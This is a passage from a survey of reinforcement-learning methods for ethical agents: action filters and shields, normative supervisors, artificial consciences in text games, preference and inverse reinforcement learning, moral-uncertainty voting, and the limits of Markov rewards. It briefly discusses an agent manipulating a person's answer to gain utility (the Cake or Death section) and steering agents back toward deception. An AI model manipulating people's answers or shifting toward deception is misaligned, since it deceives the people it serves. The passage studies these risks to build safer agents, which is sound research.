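The correction weakens one of the arguments for filters. Designers can still change the rules without retraining the agent, and a new prohibition takes effect at once. But the agent's Q-values still reflect the old rules, so it may walk into one lobby after another until it has relearned those values.

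Filtering the update can also make learning faster. Kalweit and colleagues compared it with tabular Q-learning that received an infinite penalty for entering an unsafe state. In their test problems, most of the attractive routes led through unsafe states. The filtered agent needed 25% fewer samples to find the best safe route when there was one distracting branch, and up to 90% fewer when there were ten, because it spent no time on branches it could never use.

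They then trained deep Q-networks to change lanes on a simulated motorway. The reward measured how close the car was to its desired speed. The rules prohibited unsafe lane changes, required the car to keep right when there was room, and, for comfort, allowed at most two lane changes in ten seconds. All the agents learned from the same 500,000 recorded steps. Only the agent with the filtered update drove fast while obeying every rule at every step. The agent that applied the rules only when choosing actions never changed lanes in any of its ten training runs. Agents penalised for breaking the keep-right and comfort rules were either fast with many violations or slow with few, across 50 settings of the weights for each method. Kalweit and colleagues searched for those weights with half the training steps of the main experiment, so better settings may exist.

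In some machines the agent never sees the list of permitted actions. An industrial robot may reject a command that would move an arm too far, or hand control to a backup system. Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, point out that such an agent can't learn from its mistakes. They added a term to the training loss of a deep Q-network so that it also learns from rejected actions. Their agent chose forbidden actions less often during training than a standard deep Q-network and approached the best policy sooner.

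### Shields that plan ahead

A filter that checks one action at a time would let the agent enter the "alley", where the only way forward injures someone. The filter would then block that way, leaving the agent with no permitted action. A shield, as Alshiekh and colleagues use the term, is a filter that avoids such traps by planning ahead.

Designers supply a safety rule and an abstraction of the environment. The rule is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always, never or next be the case. The abstraction is a simplified model that covers everything the environment might do, but not how likely each event is. An algorithm combines the two into a game between the agent and the environment, which the agent loses if it ever breaks the rule. The algorithm then finds every state from which the agent can avoid ever losing, whatever the environment does. The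 shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to one of these states. Assuming the agent can't stop in the alley, the alley isn't one of them, so the shield forbids entering it. The shield still permits "lobby", because that room contains a harmless act. The agent needs the filtered update to learn that the trip isn't worth making.

One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 flow out. To limit wear, the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds. Opening it at 94 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but the tank could gain 6 litres before the valve may close again, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93.

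Designers can place the shield before the agent, where it supplies the list of safe actions, or after it, where it replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. The second arrangement works even with a finished agent that has no information about the shield. If the agent is still learning, designers must decide whether to punish the action the shield rejected or assign it the reward that the replacement received. They cannot remove the shield after training in either case. A punished action may still end up in the final policy, and an action assigned the replacement's reward seems good to the agent because its value comes only from the replacement's results.

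Alshiekh and colleagues show that algorithms which converge in an ordinary MDP also converge with a shield, if the agent can observe the shield's internal state and the shield picks replacements by a fixed rule. They tested shields with tabular Q-learning, SARSA and deep Q-networks. A simulated car with an unshielded deep Q-network was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In the Atari game Seaquest, a shield that enforced two rules about when a submarine may surface did not change the agent's score. In one grid world, however, most shielded agents learned a safe route that was not the best. Only the agent that submitted a ranked list of its top three actions, and was not punished for rejected ones, found the best route.

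The guarantee holds only if the abstraction is accurate, and Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an abstraction the main downside of their method. They argue that this need is unavoidable, since identifying the unsafe actions in a state requires some knowledge of what the actions do. Their shield also treats all possible violations alike, however improbable, so it may keep a car parked, just as requiring zero expected violations can.

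### Reasoning from norms

Temporal logic suits rules such as "never overflow", but a filter for social and legal norms needs a logic that can handle exceptions, priorities and definitions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) describes such a filter, called a normative supervisor. It uses defeasible deontic logic, in which stronger rules can override obligations, prohibitions and permissions. At each step, the supervisor translates the current state into facts and the norms into rules of this logic. A theorem prover then derives which actions the norms forbid, and the agent chooses from the rest.

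The test case is a version of Pac-Man in which eating ghosts is wrong. The prover derives this prohibition, which no rule states directly, from three norms: Pac-Man must be benevolent, eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. A designer can follow the derivation.

Sometimes every available action breaks a norm. The supervisor then scores each action by how much of the normative system it violates and permits only those with the lowest score. This lets the agent still act, but its options depend on the scoring method. A score that only counted broken norms, for example, would be the same for trespassing as for injuring someone.

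Conflicts between norms are easier to resolve if the designers have ranked the norms. When a duty outranks a prohibition, the agent must do its duty, and under the logic the act counts as fully compliant even though it breaks the prohibition. Neufeld notes that this is reasonable if the conflict arose by chance, but less so if the agent caused it.

Duties that arise only after a violation are harder to handle. Suppose a courier robot must deliver a parcel and, if it doesn't, must notify the customer. It can do only one thing at a time, so the duty to deliver forbids every other action, including notifying. In Neufeld's formalisation, that prohibition is strict and defeats the second duty. The supervisor therefore classes notifying the customer and doing nothing as equally wrong, and an agent that learns from these classifications has no reason to prefer notifying.

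Neufeld trained tabular agents for 9,000 games on a small grid with one ghost and tested them over 1,000. Winning was worth 500 points and eating the ghost 200. Some agents learned from the task reward alone, while others also received a penalty in training whenever the supervisor classified an action as forbidden. Neufeld tested both kinds with and without the supervisor filtering their actions.

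| Training | Filter during testing | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | no | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Task reward only | yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| With norm penalty | no | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| With norm penalty | yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

Adding the filter to an agent that had trained without it eliminated the violations but also nearly all of its score. This is another case of the lobby problem. Neufeld compares the agent to a car that drives up to a private road and has to turn back at the gate. The second kind of agent learned from the penalty to plan around the prohibition, but without the filter it still ate about one ghost in every seven games. With both the penalty and the filter, the agent played better than any other and ate one ghost in 1,000 games. That happened when Pac-Man ran into the ghost just as he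 swallowed the pellet that makes ghosts edible. The supervisor works from the current state and doesn't model what will happen next, so it can't predict such accidents.

Somebody still has to write down the norms and their exceptions. Alcaraz recently proposed supervising the learning agent with several advisers. These advisers represent parties such as the user, the manufacturer and the police, and present arguments about whether a norm applies in the current context. Finding all the reasons for and against each norm by hand may be harder than writing the norms, so Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts these reasons from data.

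### An artificial conscience for text games

When the actions are sentences, no list can cover them all, so researchers have used trained classifiers as filters instead. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) built a test for this from 25 text adventures that Infocom published in the 1980s. Annotators spent six months marking every morally significant event in more than 400,000 lines of source code and rating its severity from 1 to 3. In expert walkthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

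The agent used a language model to propose actions and a Q-learning network to choose among them. A second language model, trained on everyday moral judgements, scored how wrong each proposed action was. If the score exceeded a threshold, the agent subtracted 10 from the action's Q-value, which in practice banned the action. Hendrycks and colleagues compared this with a penalty proportional to the score, a 0.5 penalty on the reward, and versions that used the annotators' labels instead of the second model's scores. Immorality in the table is the total severity of harm to others in an episode.

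| Agent | Immorality | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No conscience | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Classifier, fixed penalty above a threshold | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Classifier, proportional penalty | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Classifier, penalty in the reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| True labels, fixed penalty | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| True labels, penalty in the reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |

The classifier reduced immorality by 39%. (The paper's text gives 64%, which is roughly how much higher the score is without the classifier than with it.) With true labels the reduction was 96%, so most of the remaining immorality came from the classifier's mistakes rather than from how the agent used its output. The classifier was right only 63.4% of the time on a hard set of moral questions, and its input for each action was a bare sentence such as "I take the lamp", which doesn't specify whose lamp it was.

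The proportional penalty did worse on both measures because it let the classifier's uncertainty about harmless actions disturb the agent's choices. The penalty in the reward was also less effective, though a 0.5-point penalty in the reward is hardly equal in strength to a 10-point penalty at the moment of choice. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a reward has the basic advantage of being able to reflect what an action turned out to do.

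They conclude that a conscience need not reduce performance. However, none of these agents completed as much as 4% of a game on average. The expert walkthroughs, which take few unnecessary immoral actions, scored 14.12 for immorality while completing 100%. Finishing the games evidently requires some wrongdoing, so a conscience would probably reduce performance more in an agent good enough to get that far.

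### Steering an agent after training

In 2023, Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a larger test of the same kind. It contains 134 text games in which the player picks from a list of actions at each step. Labels mark power-seeking, reductions in other characters' wellbeing, and violations such as deception and killing. Pan and colleagues also trained a Q-learning agent with an artificial conscience, which subtracted a penalty from the Q-values of harmful actions throughout training.

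Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, wanted to avoid training a new agent for every change of values. They trained a Q-learning agent on each of ten games for points alone, and separately trained one classifier for each kind of violation on other games. The two came together only when the agent played. The method turns the agent's Q-values into probabilities, turns the classifier's scores into a second set of probabilities that favours harmless actions, and mixes the two:

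probability of an action = (1 − m) × agent's probability + m × classifier's probability

At m = 0 the agent ignores the classifier, and at m = 1 the classifier decides alone.

For intermediate values of m, this filter is soft and rather weak. If the only actions are the shortcut and the detour, with Q-values of 10 and 9, the usual softmax formula gives the shortcut a probability of 73%. If m is 0.5 and the classifier gives a 100% probability that the shortcut is wrong, the probability of choosing it falls to 37%, so the agent still injures someone in more than a third of its episodes.

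The table shows points as a percentage of those available, and violations relative to those of an agent that acts at random. The figures for the steered agents are averages over agents that each targeted one kind of violation.

| Agent | Points | All violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 |
| Points only | 29.7 | 162 |
| Conscience during training | 27.7 | 106 |
| Steered, m = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 |
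| Steered, m = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Steered, m = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |
| True labels | 13.1 | 82 |

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method improves on the training-time conscience, and it does reach lower violation totals and is better at reducing a chosen kind of violation. An agent steered against deception with m = 0.5 scored 79 for deception, compared with 98 for the agent with the conscience. But at the same total of 106 violations, the agent trained with a conscience earned 27.7% of the points, compared with 19.2% for the steered agent. Part of this gap may arise because the Q-values took no account of the classifier, as in the lobby example. Mixing probabilities also makes the agent act more randomly, which can disrupt a long plan.

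Even the agent that read the true labels committed 82% as many violations as the random agent. It avoided only one kind of violation at a time, and in some scenes every option was wrong. In some games, deception is the milder alternative to killing, so an agent steered away from one tended to do more of the other.

Because steering requires no retraining, it is also easy to reverse. Mujtaba and colleagues took the agents that had trained with a conscience and steered them towards violations. With m = 0.8, deception rose from 98 to 162, above the 142 of the agent trained for points alone. They present this reversibility as useful, since an earlier alignment might have been mistaken. It also means a filter protects people only while someone trustworthy controls it.

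### Missed actions and harmful sequences

The classifiers in the 2025 experiments caught about 90% of violations on average, but they also raised many false alarms. Judging by the figures for killing, only about one in nine of the actions flagged as killing actually was. Mujtaba and colleagues accept this because a false alarm only makes the agent more cautious. That is reasonable in a game, but a hard filter with the same error rate would often forbid the harmless action an agent needs.

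Missed violations are more dangerous than the classifier's average miss rate suggests, because the filter doesn't change the agent's incentives. Suppose a state offers ten harmful actions that all earn more reward than any harmless one, and the classifier misses each independently with a probability of 10%. The chance that it misses at least one is 65%, and the agent will then choose a harmful action because it has the highest Q-value of those that remain. An agent with an ethical reward would at least have learned from the consequences that the action reduced its reward.

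It is also easier for a filter to forbid a single act than a sequence of acts. Buying weedkiller, carrying it into a kitchen and filling a jug are each innocent, so a filter that checks them separately would allow all three. To forbid the sequence, the filter needs a memory of earlier acts. One of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds contained bombs on which the robot could stand for two steps but not three, so the shield had to count the steps. The agent has to observe that count as well, or the filter's decision would depend on something outside the state. Each further rule of this kind can multiply the number of states.

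To enforce the limit on lane changes, Kalweit and colleagues trained their agent to estimate how many times it would change lanes over the next five steps if it took a given action and then followed its current policy. The filter removed actions with an estimate above two. This method needs no model of the traffic, but it relies on estimates that may be wrong early in training and on a policy that keeps changing. Their convergence proof for such rules covers policy iteration, which uses known transition probabilities, but not the Q-learning algorithm they used on the motorway.

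With either method, designers have to specify the harmful pattern in advance. Duties pose a similar difficulty. A filter can make the agent help an injured person beside it by forbidding every other action. If the person is twenty steps away, the filter would have to forbid every step that leads elsewhere, which requires knowing the route.

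## Learning the ethical values from people

An ethical reward, a budget for violations, a ranking and a filter all require somebody, usually the designers, to decide what counts as wrong. Many researchers object to this because designers can't list every situation in which an agent might do harm, and skill at programming gives them no special authority over what is right. Anderson and Anderson, two early researchers in machine ethics, warned in 2011 against leaving ethical issues to programmers.

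Designers also have little basis for choosing the numbers. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, trained Q-learning agents to fly simulated drones across 20-by-20 grids. One drone dropped aid after a disaster, one crossed a game reserve where it could scare off the animals, and one took a defibrillator to a patient. For each task a programmer wrote five reward functions, revising the numbers after each attempt. Route quality varied a good deal with the numbers. In the reserve, the drones often disturbed animals even though the reward penalised this by 10 or 50 points.

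Rigley and colleagues propose taking reward values from models that specialists already use, such as equations for how predator and prey populations affect each other. These rewards mostly beat the average hand-written one, though the best hand-written rewards did as well in the defibrillator task and sometimes better in the disaster task. Rigley and colleagues also used the damage and survival models to score the routes, which favours the rewards taken from those models. No ecological equation gives how many frightened animals a faster flight would justify, and other researchers have turned to people for that kind of judgement.

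### Asking what is right

Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning as a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, treat the true ethical utility as part of the state that the agent can't observe. They use a partially observable MDP, in which the agent keeps a probability for each possible hidden state. Asking a person a question is one of the actions the agent can choose, and it uses the answer to update these probabilities.

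They illustrate this with "Cake or Death", a problem from the researcher Stuart Armstrong. The agent can bake a cake for one person or kill three people. It doesn't know which is ethical, and gives each possibility a probability of 50%. Baking earns a reward of 1 if baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 if killing is ethical. The wrong act earns nothing, and there is no penalty for asking questions.

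| Plan | If baking is right | If killing is right | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake at once | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill at once | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then do what is right | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Asking is the best first step, even though it brings no reward by itself, because the answer lets the agent do the right thing in either case. The agent asks because it is uncertain and would stop once it was sure, so nobody has to add a rule that it should consult people.

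Armstrong had used the problem to warn about agents whose values become whatever they are told. Such an agent would get more utility, 3, from hearing "killing", so it has a reason to manipulate the answer. Treating the true utility as a hidden fact removes that reason, because if the agent arranged to hear "killing" every time, it would learn nothing from the answer, and acting on it would have an expected utility of 1.5 instead of 2.

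Critics object to the reward of 3 because it makes killing the agent's default. If asking a question reduced the reward by more than 0.5, or nobody were there to answer, the agent would kill three people on even odds, and it would keep preferring to kill until the probability that killing is right fell below a quarter. The example also treats killing three people wrongly as no worse than baking an unwanted cake. With a penalty of 10 for wrongful killing, killing without asking would be worth 1.5 − 5 = −3.5. Designers would have to choose that penalty too, and Rigley and colleagues count the 2016 paper among those in which programmers set ethical values by intuition. The agent learns which of the designers' candidate utilities is correct, so asking questions cannot reveal the right one if the designers left it out.

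### Inferring values from behaviour

Observing people's behaviour takes up less of their time than asking them questions. Inverse reinforcement learning uses observed behaviour to find a reward that would make it optimal, which reverses the usual problem of finding the best behaviour for a given reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed algorithms for it in 2000. In a common version, the program guesses a reward, computes a policy for it, and compares how often that policy and the observed people take each action in each state. It then adjusts the reward to reduce the difference, and repeats the process until the frequencies match closely.

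An agent that only copies people's actions has nothing to copy in a situation where it has never seen them act, but one that has inferred their reward can work out what to do there, provided the inferred reward is right. The right reward is hard to identify because many rewards fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since it makes every policy equally good.

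Suppose the agent watches people at Start, and all of them take the detour. With the goal worth 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, this shows that their ethical weight w is above 1, but a weight of 2 fits the observations just as well as a weight of 1,000. If the agent learns a weight of 2 and then moves to a place where the goal is worth 100, it will value the shortcut at 98 and the detour at 90, and will injure someone, which the people it watched might never have done.

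Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Two rewards that differ only by a potential-based bonus have the same best policies everywhere, so the agent can infer either one. The size of an ethical weight does matter, but people's behaviour reveals it only when they face choices close to the point where they would change their minds.

### Switching between two policies

Noothigattu and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*, used inverse reinforcement learning to learn a constraint that nobody had written into the reward. Their test was Pac-Man, with the constraint that he should not eat ghosts, although the game awards points for it. The agent has three parts:

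- A constrained policy, which comes from demonstrations of acceptable play. Inverse reinforcement learning extracts a reward from the demonstrations, and ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy for that reward.
- A task policy, which the agent learns separately from the game's own points.
- A controller, which looks at the current situation and decides which of the two policies makes the next move.

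The controller is a contextual bandit, a simple learner that picks one of several options in each situation and learns from the reward for that choice. This reward combines the game's points with the reward inferred from the demonstrations, in proportions the designers set.

Noothigattu and colleagues report that the agent could learn to play well, stay within the demonstrated constraint, and combine the two in complex ways. An observer can also see which policy selects the action at each step, which would not be possible with a single network trained on a summed reward.

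The proportions in the controller's payoff act as an ethical weight, so the designers still decide how much the constraint matters relative to points. Switching can also waste effort, as adding a filter after training does, because the agent may prepare to eat a ghost under the task policy just before the controller switches to the constrained policy.

### Uncertainty between ethical theories

Asking and watching both assume that there is one set of values to find. Moral philosophers disagree about which ethical theory is correct, and an agent may have to act before anyone settles the question. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) give the agent several theories. Each theory has its own reward, called choice-worthiness, and a credence, the probability that the theory is correct. The credences add up to 1.

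An agent can combine ethical theories by multiplying each theory's reward by its credence and adding the results, but this requires the theories to measure right and wrong in the same units, which may not exist. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will hit five people unless the agent switches it to a track where it will hit one. Under utilitarianism, harms count whoever causes them, so switching scores −1 and doing nothing scores −5. Under deontology, only harms that the agent causes count here, so the scores are −1 and 0. With equal credences, switching gets −1 and doing nothing −2.5, so the agent switches. If the designers write the deontological objection as −10 instead of −1, deontology still ranks the two options the same way, but switching now gets −5.5, so the agent does nothing.

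Ecoffet and Lehman therefore look for a voting system in which a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on the scale of its reward. In Nash voting, each theory has the same budget of votes for the episode. A separate learner for each theory casts its votes for or against actions, and is trained with PPO to maximize that theory's reward. The agent multiplies the votes by the credences and takes the action with the highest total.

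Because the learners vote tactically, the results can be bad. In a single trolley problem, each learner puts its whole voting budget on its favourite action, so the theory with the higher credence wins even if far more is at stake under the other. With a credence of 51% in deontology, the agent does nothing whether the trolley is about to hit two people or ten. When an episode contains two trolley problems, the learners save votes for the one with higher stakes, and the number of people then affects the agent's choice.

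Nash voting also fails to find compromises. In a second version of the problem, the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, switch the trolley to a track with two people on it, or do nothing and let it hit X people. Pushing ranks first under utilitarianism, and doing nothing ranks first under deontology. Switching ranks second under both when X is above 2, but Nash voting almost never selected it.

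Variance voting prevents tactics by computing the votes from each theory's Q-values. A theory's vote for an action is

(Q-value of the action − average Q-value in that state) / spread

where the spread measures how much the theory's Q-values typically differ between actions, averaged over the states the agent visits. Multiplying all of a theory's rewards by ten also multiplies its spread by ten, so the votes stay the same. Since the spread is an average over many situations, a theory still votes more strongly when more is at stake than usual.

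Suppose the second dilemma is a single choice, X varies evenly between 1 and 10, and the credences are equal. The spreads are then about 2.29 for utilitarianism and 1.70 for deontology. The scores below leave out the averages, which shift all three options equally.

| Option | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Score if X = 3 | Score if X = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | −1 | −4 | −1.40 | −1.40 |
| Switch | −2 | −1 | −0.73 | −0.73 |
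| Do nothing | −X | 0 | −0.66 | −1.75 |

With three people on the track the agent does nothing, and with eight it takes the compromise.

Variance voting has a different flaw. Adding an option that neither theory recommends can change the result. Ecoffet and Lehman showed this by adding a "doomsday" action to the original trolley problem, worth −300 to utilitarianism and −10 to deontology. The action increases the utilitarian spread much more than the deontological one, which weakens the utilitarian vote on everything else. In a one-step version with equal credences and no doomsday action, the agent switches the trolley if it would otherwise hit more than about six people. With the doomsday action, that threshold rises to about 32. Nash voting did not have this problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no deterministic voting rule can respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant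 options, and also prevent a single voter from dictating the outcome.

Choosing a theory at random, with probability equal to its credence, avoids Arrow's theorem but is dangerous. If a theory with a credence of 0.1% favours a catastrophe, an agent that picks a theory again at every step will eventually cause it.

The agent can't learn each theory's Q-values by ordinary Q-learning, for the same reason that designers can't just add separate Q-tables. In another of Ecoffet and Lehman's dilemmas, the agent has to lie to a guard before it can push the large man. Utilitarian Q-values learned separately are calculated as if the push will follow, so the agent lies. Deontology then wins the vote on pushing, so the agent doesn't push the man and the lie achieves nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman correct this with Variance-SARSA, a form of SARSA that updates each theory's Q-values using the action the agent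 actually takes next, after the vote. The method converges if the spreads stabilize, which they did in the experiments. But Ecoffet and Lehman also constructed an MDP in which the spreads never stabilize, because each choice changes them so that the other choice wins the next vote.

The evidence comes from small grids with one training run for each variant. Nash voting often failed to reach a stable result, and in those cases Ecoffet and Lehman show the outcome they judged to best represent the equilibrium. The networks take the credences as an input, so designers can change the credences without retraining. The credences may come from the designers' beliefs or from a survey of the people affected.

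### Learning one person's values from comparisons

Ecoffet and Lehman write each theory's reward by hand. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) specify only the names of the relevant values and learn the rewards from data. They separate what a value means, which they assume a society largely agrees on, from how much weight an individual gives it.

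The meanings come from comparisons. For each value, experts look at two trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, and state how much better one serves the value than the other. If A and B are the totals that the two trajectories earn on that value, the strength of the preference for the first is

eᴬ / (eᴬ + eᴮ)

Totals of 2 and 1 give 0.73, and totals of 5 and 1 give 0.98. A neural network then learns a reward for each step that reproduces these figures. Comparisons between two poor trajectories are useful because optimal behaviour alone would show which option is best but not how the rest rank. The next stage needs the strength of the preferences as well as their order, because it adds the values together and a large gain on one may outweigh a small loss on another.

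The weights come from inverse reinforcement learning. The program observes an individual's behaviour and looks for the weights under which the sum of the learned rewards would produce it.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested both stages on simulated people. In a firefighting task, where the values were professionalism and saving lives no matter what, the program learned from 10,000 comparisons for each value. It recovered the individuals' weights to within about 0.002 and predicted more than 99% of their preferences between random pairs of trajectories. In a route-choice task on part of Shanghai's road network, it reproduced the drivers' routes perfectly but sometimes got their weights wrong.

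| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Preferences predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.941, 0.004, 0.055 | 99.0% |

The first driver did not care about sustainability at all, but the program gave it a weight of almost 15%. Fast routes on these roads also tend to use less fuel, so drivers who want to save fuel make much the same choices as drivers who want to save time. This is another example of the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning. The error does no harm on this network, but it could produce the wrong routes in a city where the fastest roads used the most fuel.

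The data were also better than real people could supply. The strengths of preference came from the true rewards, without noise, and the program had the individuals' complete policies rather than a sample of their trips. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that people could rate each trajectory on a simple scale instead. They had already tested a related method on real data in 2025, but only for one-off choices, and have not yet experimented with real data on sequences of decisions.

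### Learning the values of a society

In a second paper from the same research group, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) learn from many people at once. They learn a shared meaning for each value, a small number of groups of people who weight the values differently, and a policy for each group. The data are simpler than in the single-person study. For each pair of trajectories, a person states which one serves each value better and which one they prefer overall, or that they are indifferent.

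The algorithm repeatedly assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their preferences, then adjusts the rewards and weights to fit the new groups. Meanwhile, a multi-objective form of Q-learning trains a policy that takes the weights as input. As this policy improves, people give their preferences between new trajectories that it produces.

The new questions were essential. The table gives average results over ten runs of the firefighting task, with 15 simulated people who had five different sets of weights. The last column shows how well the learned policies cover the possible trade-offs between the two values. Q-learning with the true rewards scored 40.52 on this measure.

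| Method | Preferences predicted | Quality of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of comparisons | 91.5% | 0 |
| Earlier method with new questions, no groups during learning | 92.2% | 35.35 |
| New method, with questions and groups | 96.8% | 38.98 |

The first method correctly predicted more than 90% of preferences, yet its policies were worthless. A policy that maximises a learned reward favours the trajectories with the highest predicted reward, even if they are unlike any that people have compared, and the reward may be badly wrong for those trajectories. Accurate preference prediction is therefore weak evidence that an agent will behave well.

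In a second task, with the simulated car that has to balance safety, comfort and reaching its destination, the new method predicted 90.8% of overall preferences. It was worse at learning what the values meant. It matched people's judgements about which of two trips was safer in 88% of cases, and about which was more comfortable in only 75%. It also sorted 28 people with 14 different sets of weights into four to six groups, so some people got a policy that better suited others in their group.

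### Habits, bad evidence and disagreement

An agent that perfectly recovered the reward behind people's behaviour might still not have good values. In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) criticise the proposal that inverse reinforcement learning could align machines with human values. Behaviour reflects habit, convenience and custom as well as values, and a record of actions does not distinguish between them. If most drivers go slightly over the speed limit near a school, the agent will infer that they value saving a few seconds more than the extra safety, though many would say they ought to slow down. Wu and Lin's method has the same weakness because it takes ordinary behaviour as its standard.

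An agent can learn from people's judgements instead of their behaviour. A driver who speeds can still judge a slower trip to be better, and researchers can collect such judgements by asking people to compare trajectories. This helps only to the extent that people's judgements are better than their habits. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object that researchers tend to let people train an agent or give it feedback without considering whether the process is appropriate or the information suitable. If many people share a prejudice, an agent that accurately learns their judgements will learn the prejudice too.

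Arnold and colleagues favour a hybrid, in which the agent has some explicit norms and learns other things from experience. The designers, or a legislature, would write "never exceed the limit near a school" as a rule, and the agent would learn from drivers how much room to leave when overtaking. This gives the designers back some of the authority that learning was meant to take away. But people can read a written norm and argue about it, which they can't do with a norm stored in a network's parameters.

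Knoks and Slavkovik raise the related problem that an agent trained on feedback can justify its decisions only by the fact that they maximised the reward. Learning a separate reward and weight for each value partly addresses this, because a user could see that a car gave safety three times the weight of comfort and complain if that seemed wrong. The weights still wouldn't explain why safety deserves that much, and as the Shanghai drivers show, different weights can fit the same behaviour.

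Many rewards fit the same behaviour, but this is less of an obstacle when the agent can choose its evidence. An agent that has seen people take the detour can ask whether they would still take it if the goal were worth 100. Asking about unusual cases narrows the range of possible weights further than any amount of watching ordinary cases would. But people may answer carelessly because they have never had to make the choice.

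Disagreement between people is harder to resolve with more data. Averaging everyone's rewards can produce a policy that suits nobody, and learning a separate policy for each group avoids this only when the groups can use different policies. For example, a car can follow its owner's preference between comfort and speed, but following its owner's view of how much risk to impose on pedestrians would override the pedestrians' views. Somebody has to choose one policy on that risk for all of them.

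The voting schemes offer a way to choose, using each group's share of the population in place of a theory's credence. But a credence is the probability that a theory is correct, and a theory that 70% of people accept does not necessarily have a 70% chance of being correct. Using population shares as credences treats a moral question as one for the majority to decide. That may be a fair way to set the rules for a shared road, but it gives little protection to a minority whom the majority is willing to put at risk.

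## Whether a reward can express a moral requirement

After people agree on how an agent should behave, designers still have to express that agreement in a form a learning algorithm can use. Standard Q-learning needs a Markov reward, a number for each step that depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Some ordinary moral requirements cannot be expressed by any reward of this kind.

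### Equal treatment

Suppose an agent in a benefits office decides two applications, one after the other. It can apply rule A or rule B to each. Either rule is acceptable, but both applicants must get the same one. The state records which applicant is at the desk, but not which rule the agent applied to the first applicant.

There are four deterministic policies: AA, BB, AB and BA, where the letters give the rules for the first and second applicants. The value of a policy is the reward for the first decision plus the discounted reward for the second. AA and BB together contain each of the four possible rewards once, and so do AB and BA. Whatever rewards the designers choose, therefore,

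V(AA) + V(BB) = V(AB) + V(BA)

The two fair policies together have the same value as the two unfair ones together, so no reward can rank both fair policies above both unfair ones. The fair policies also cannot be the only two tied for best. If each is worth 10, the unfair ones are worth 20 together, so either both are also worth 10 or one of them is worth more. The reward for the second decision is the same whichever rule the first applicant got, so the agent has no incentive to apply the same rule to the second applicant.

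In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that there are tasks no Markov reward can express, whether designers state a task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies or a partial ranking of trajectories. In one of their examples, a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, but may choose which. In another, an agent with two actions must take a different one in each of two states, which is the opposite of equal treatment.

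These cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting in small environments, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no matching reward. The more the acceptable policies in a set differed from one another, the fewer sets a reward could express.

The same work also provides algorithms that either find a suitable reward or establish that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Given a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm uses linear programming to look for a reward that favours them over the other policies that differ from one of them in a single action. Designers need to know the environment's transition probabilities to use it. In a test on a small grid with a fire, where moves slipped sideways 35% of the time, the two acceptable policies kept well away from the fire. Q-learning soon learned one of them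 from the reward the algorithm constructed. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the agent settled on slightly different behaviour.

### One good policy or a ranking of them all

A defender of rewards can answer that an agent needs only one policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, accept that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. In the benefits office, designers could give 1 point each time the agent applies rule A. Ignoring discounting, AA then earns 2 points, the two unfair policies earn 1 each, and BB earns 0. The agent learns to treat both applicants alike, even though the reward ranks BB, the other fair policy, below the two unfair ones.

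That is good enough if the designers don't care which rule the agent uses. But suppose they want it to learn which rule works better and apply that rule to both. The task rewards might be as follows.

| | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 3 | 1 |
| Rule B | 1 | 4 |

The policy AA earns 4, BB earns 5, AB earns 7 and BA earns 2. An agent with only the task reward chooses AB, which earns the most but discriminates. A large enough bonus for rule A produces AA, which is fair but earns less than BB, the other fair policy. A bonus for rule B produces BB, but the designers would have to know beforehand that B was better, which the agent was supposed to find out. The designers need a bonus for consistency, which a Markov reward can't express in this state space.

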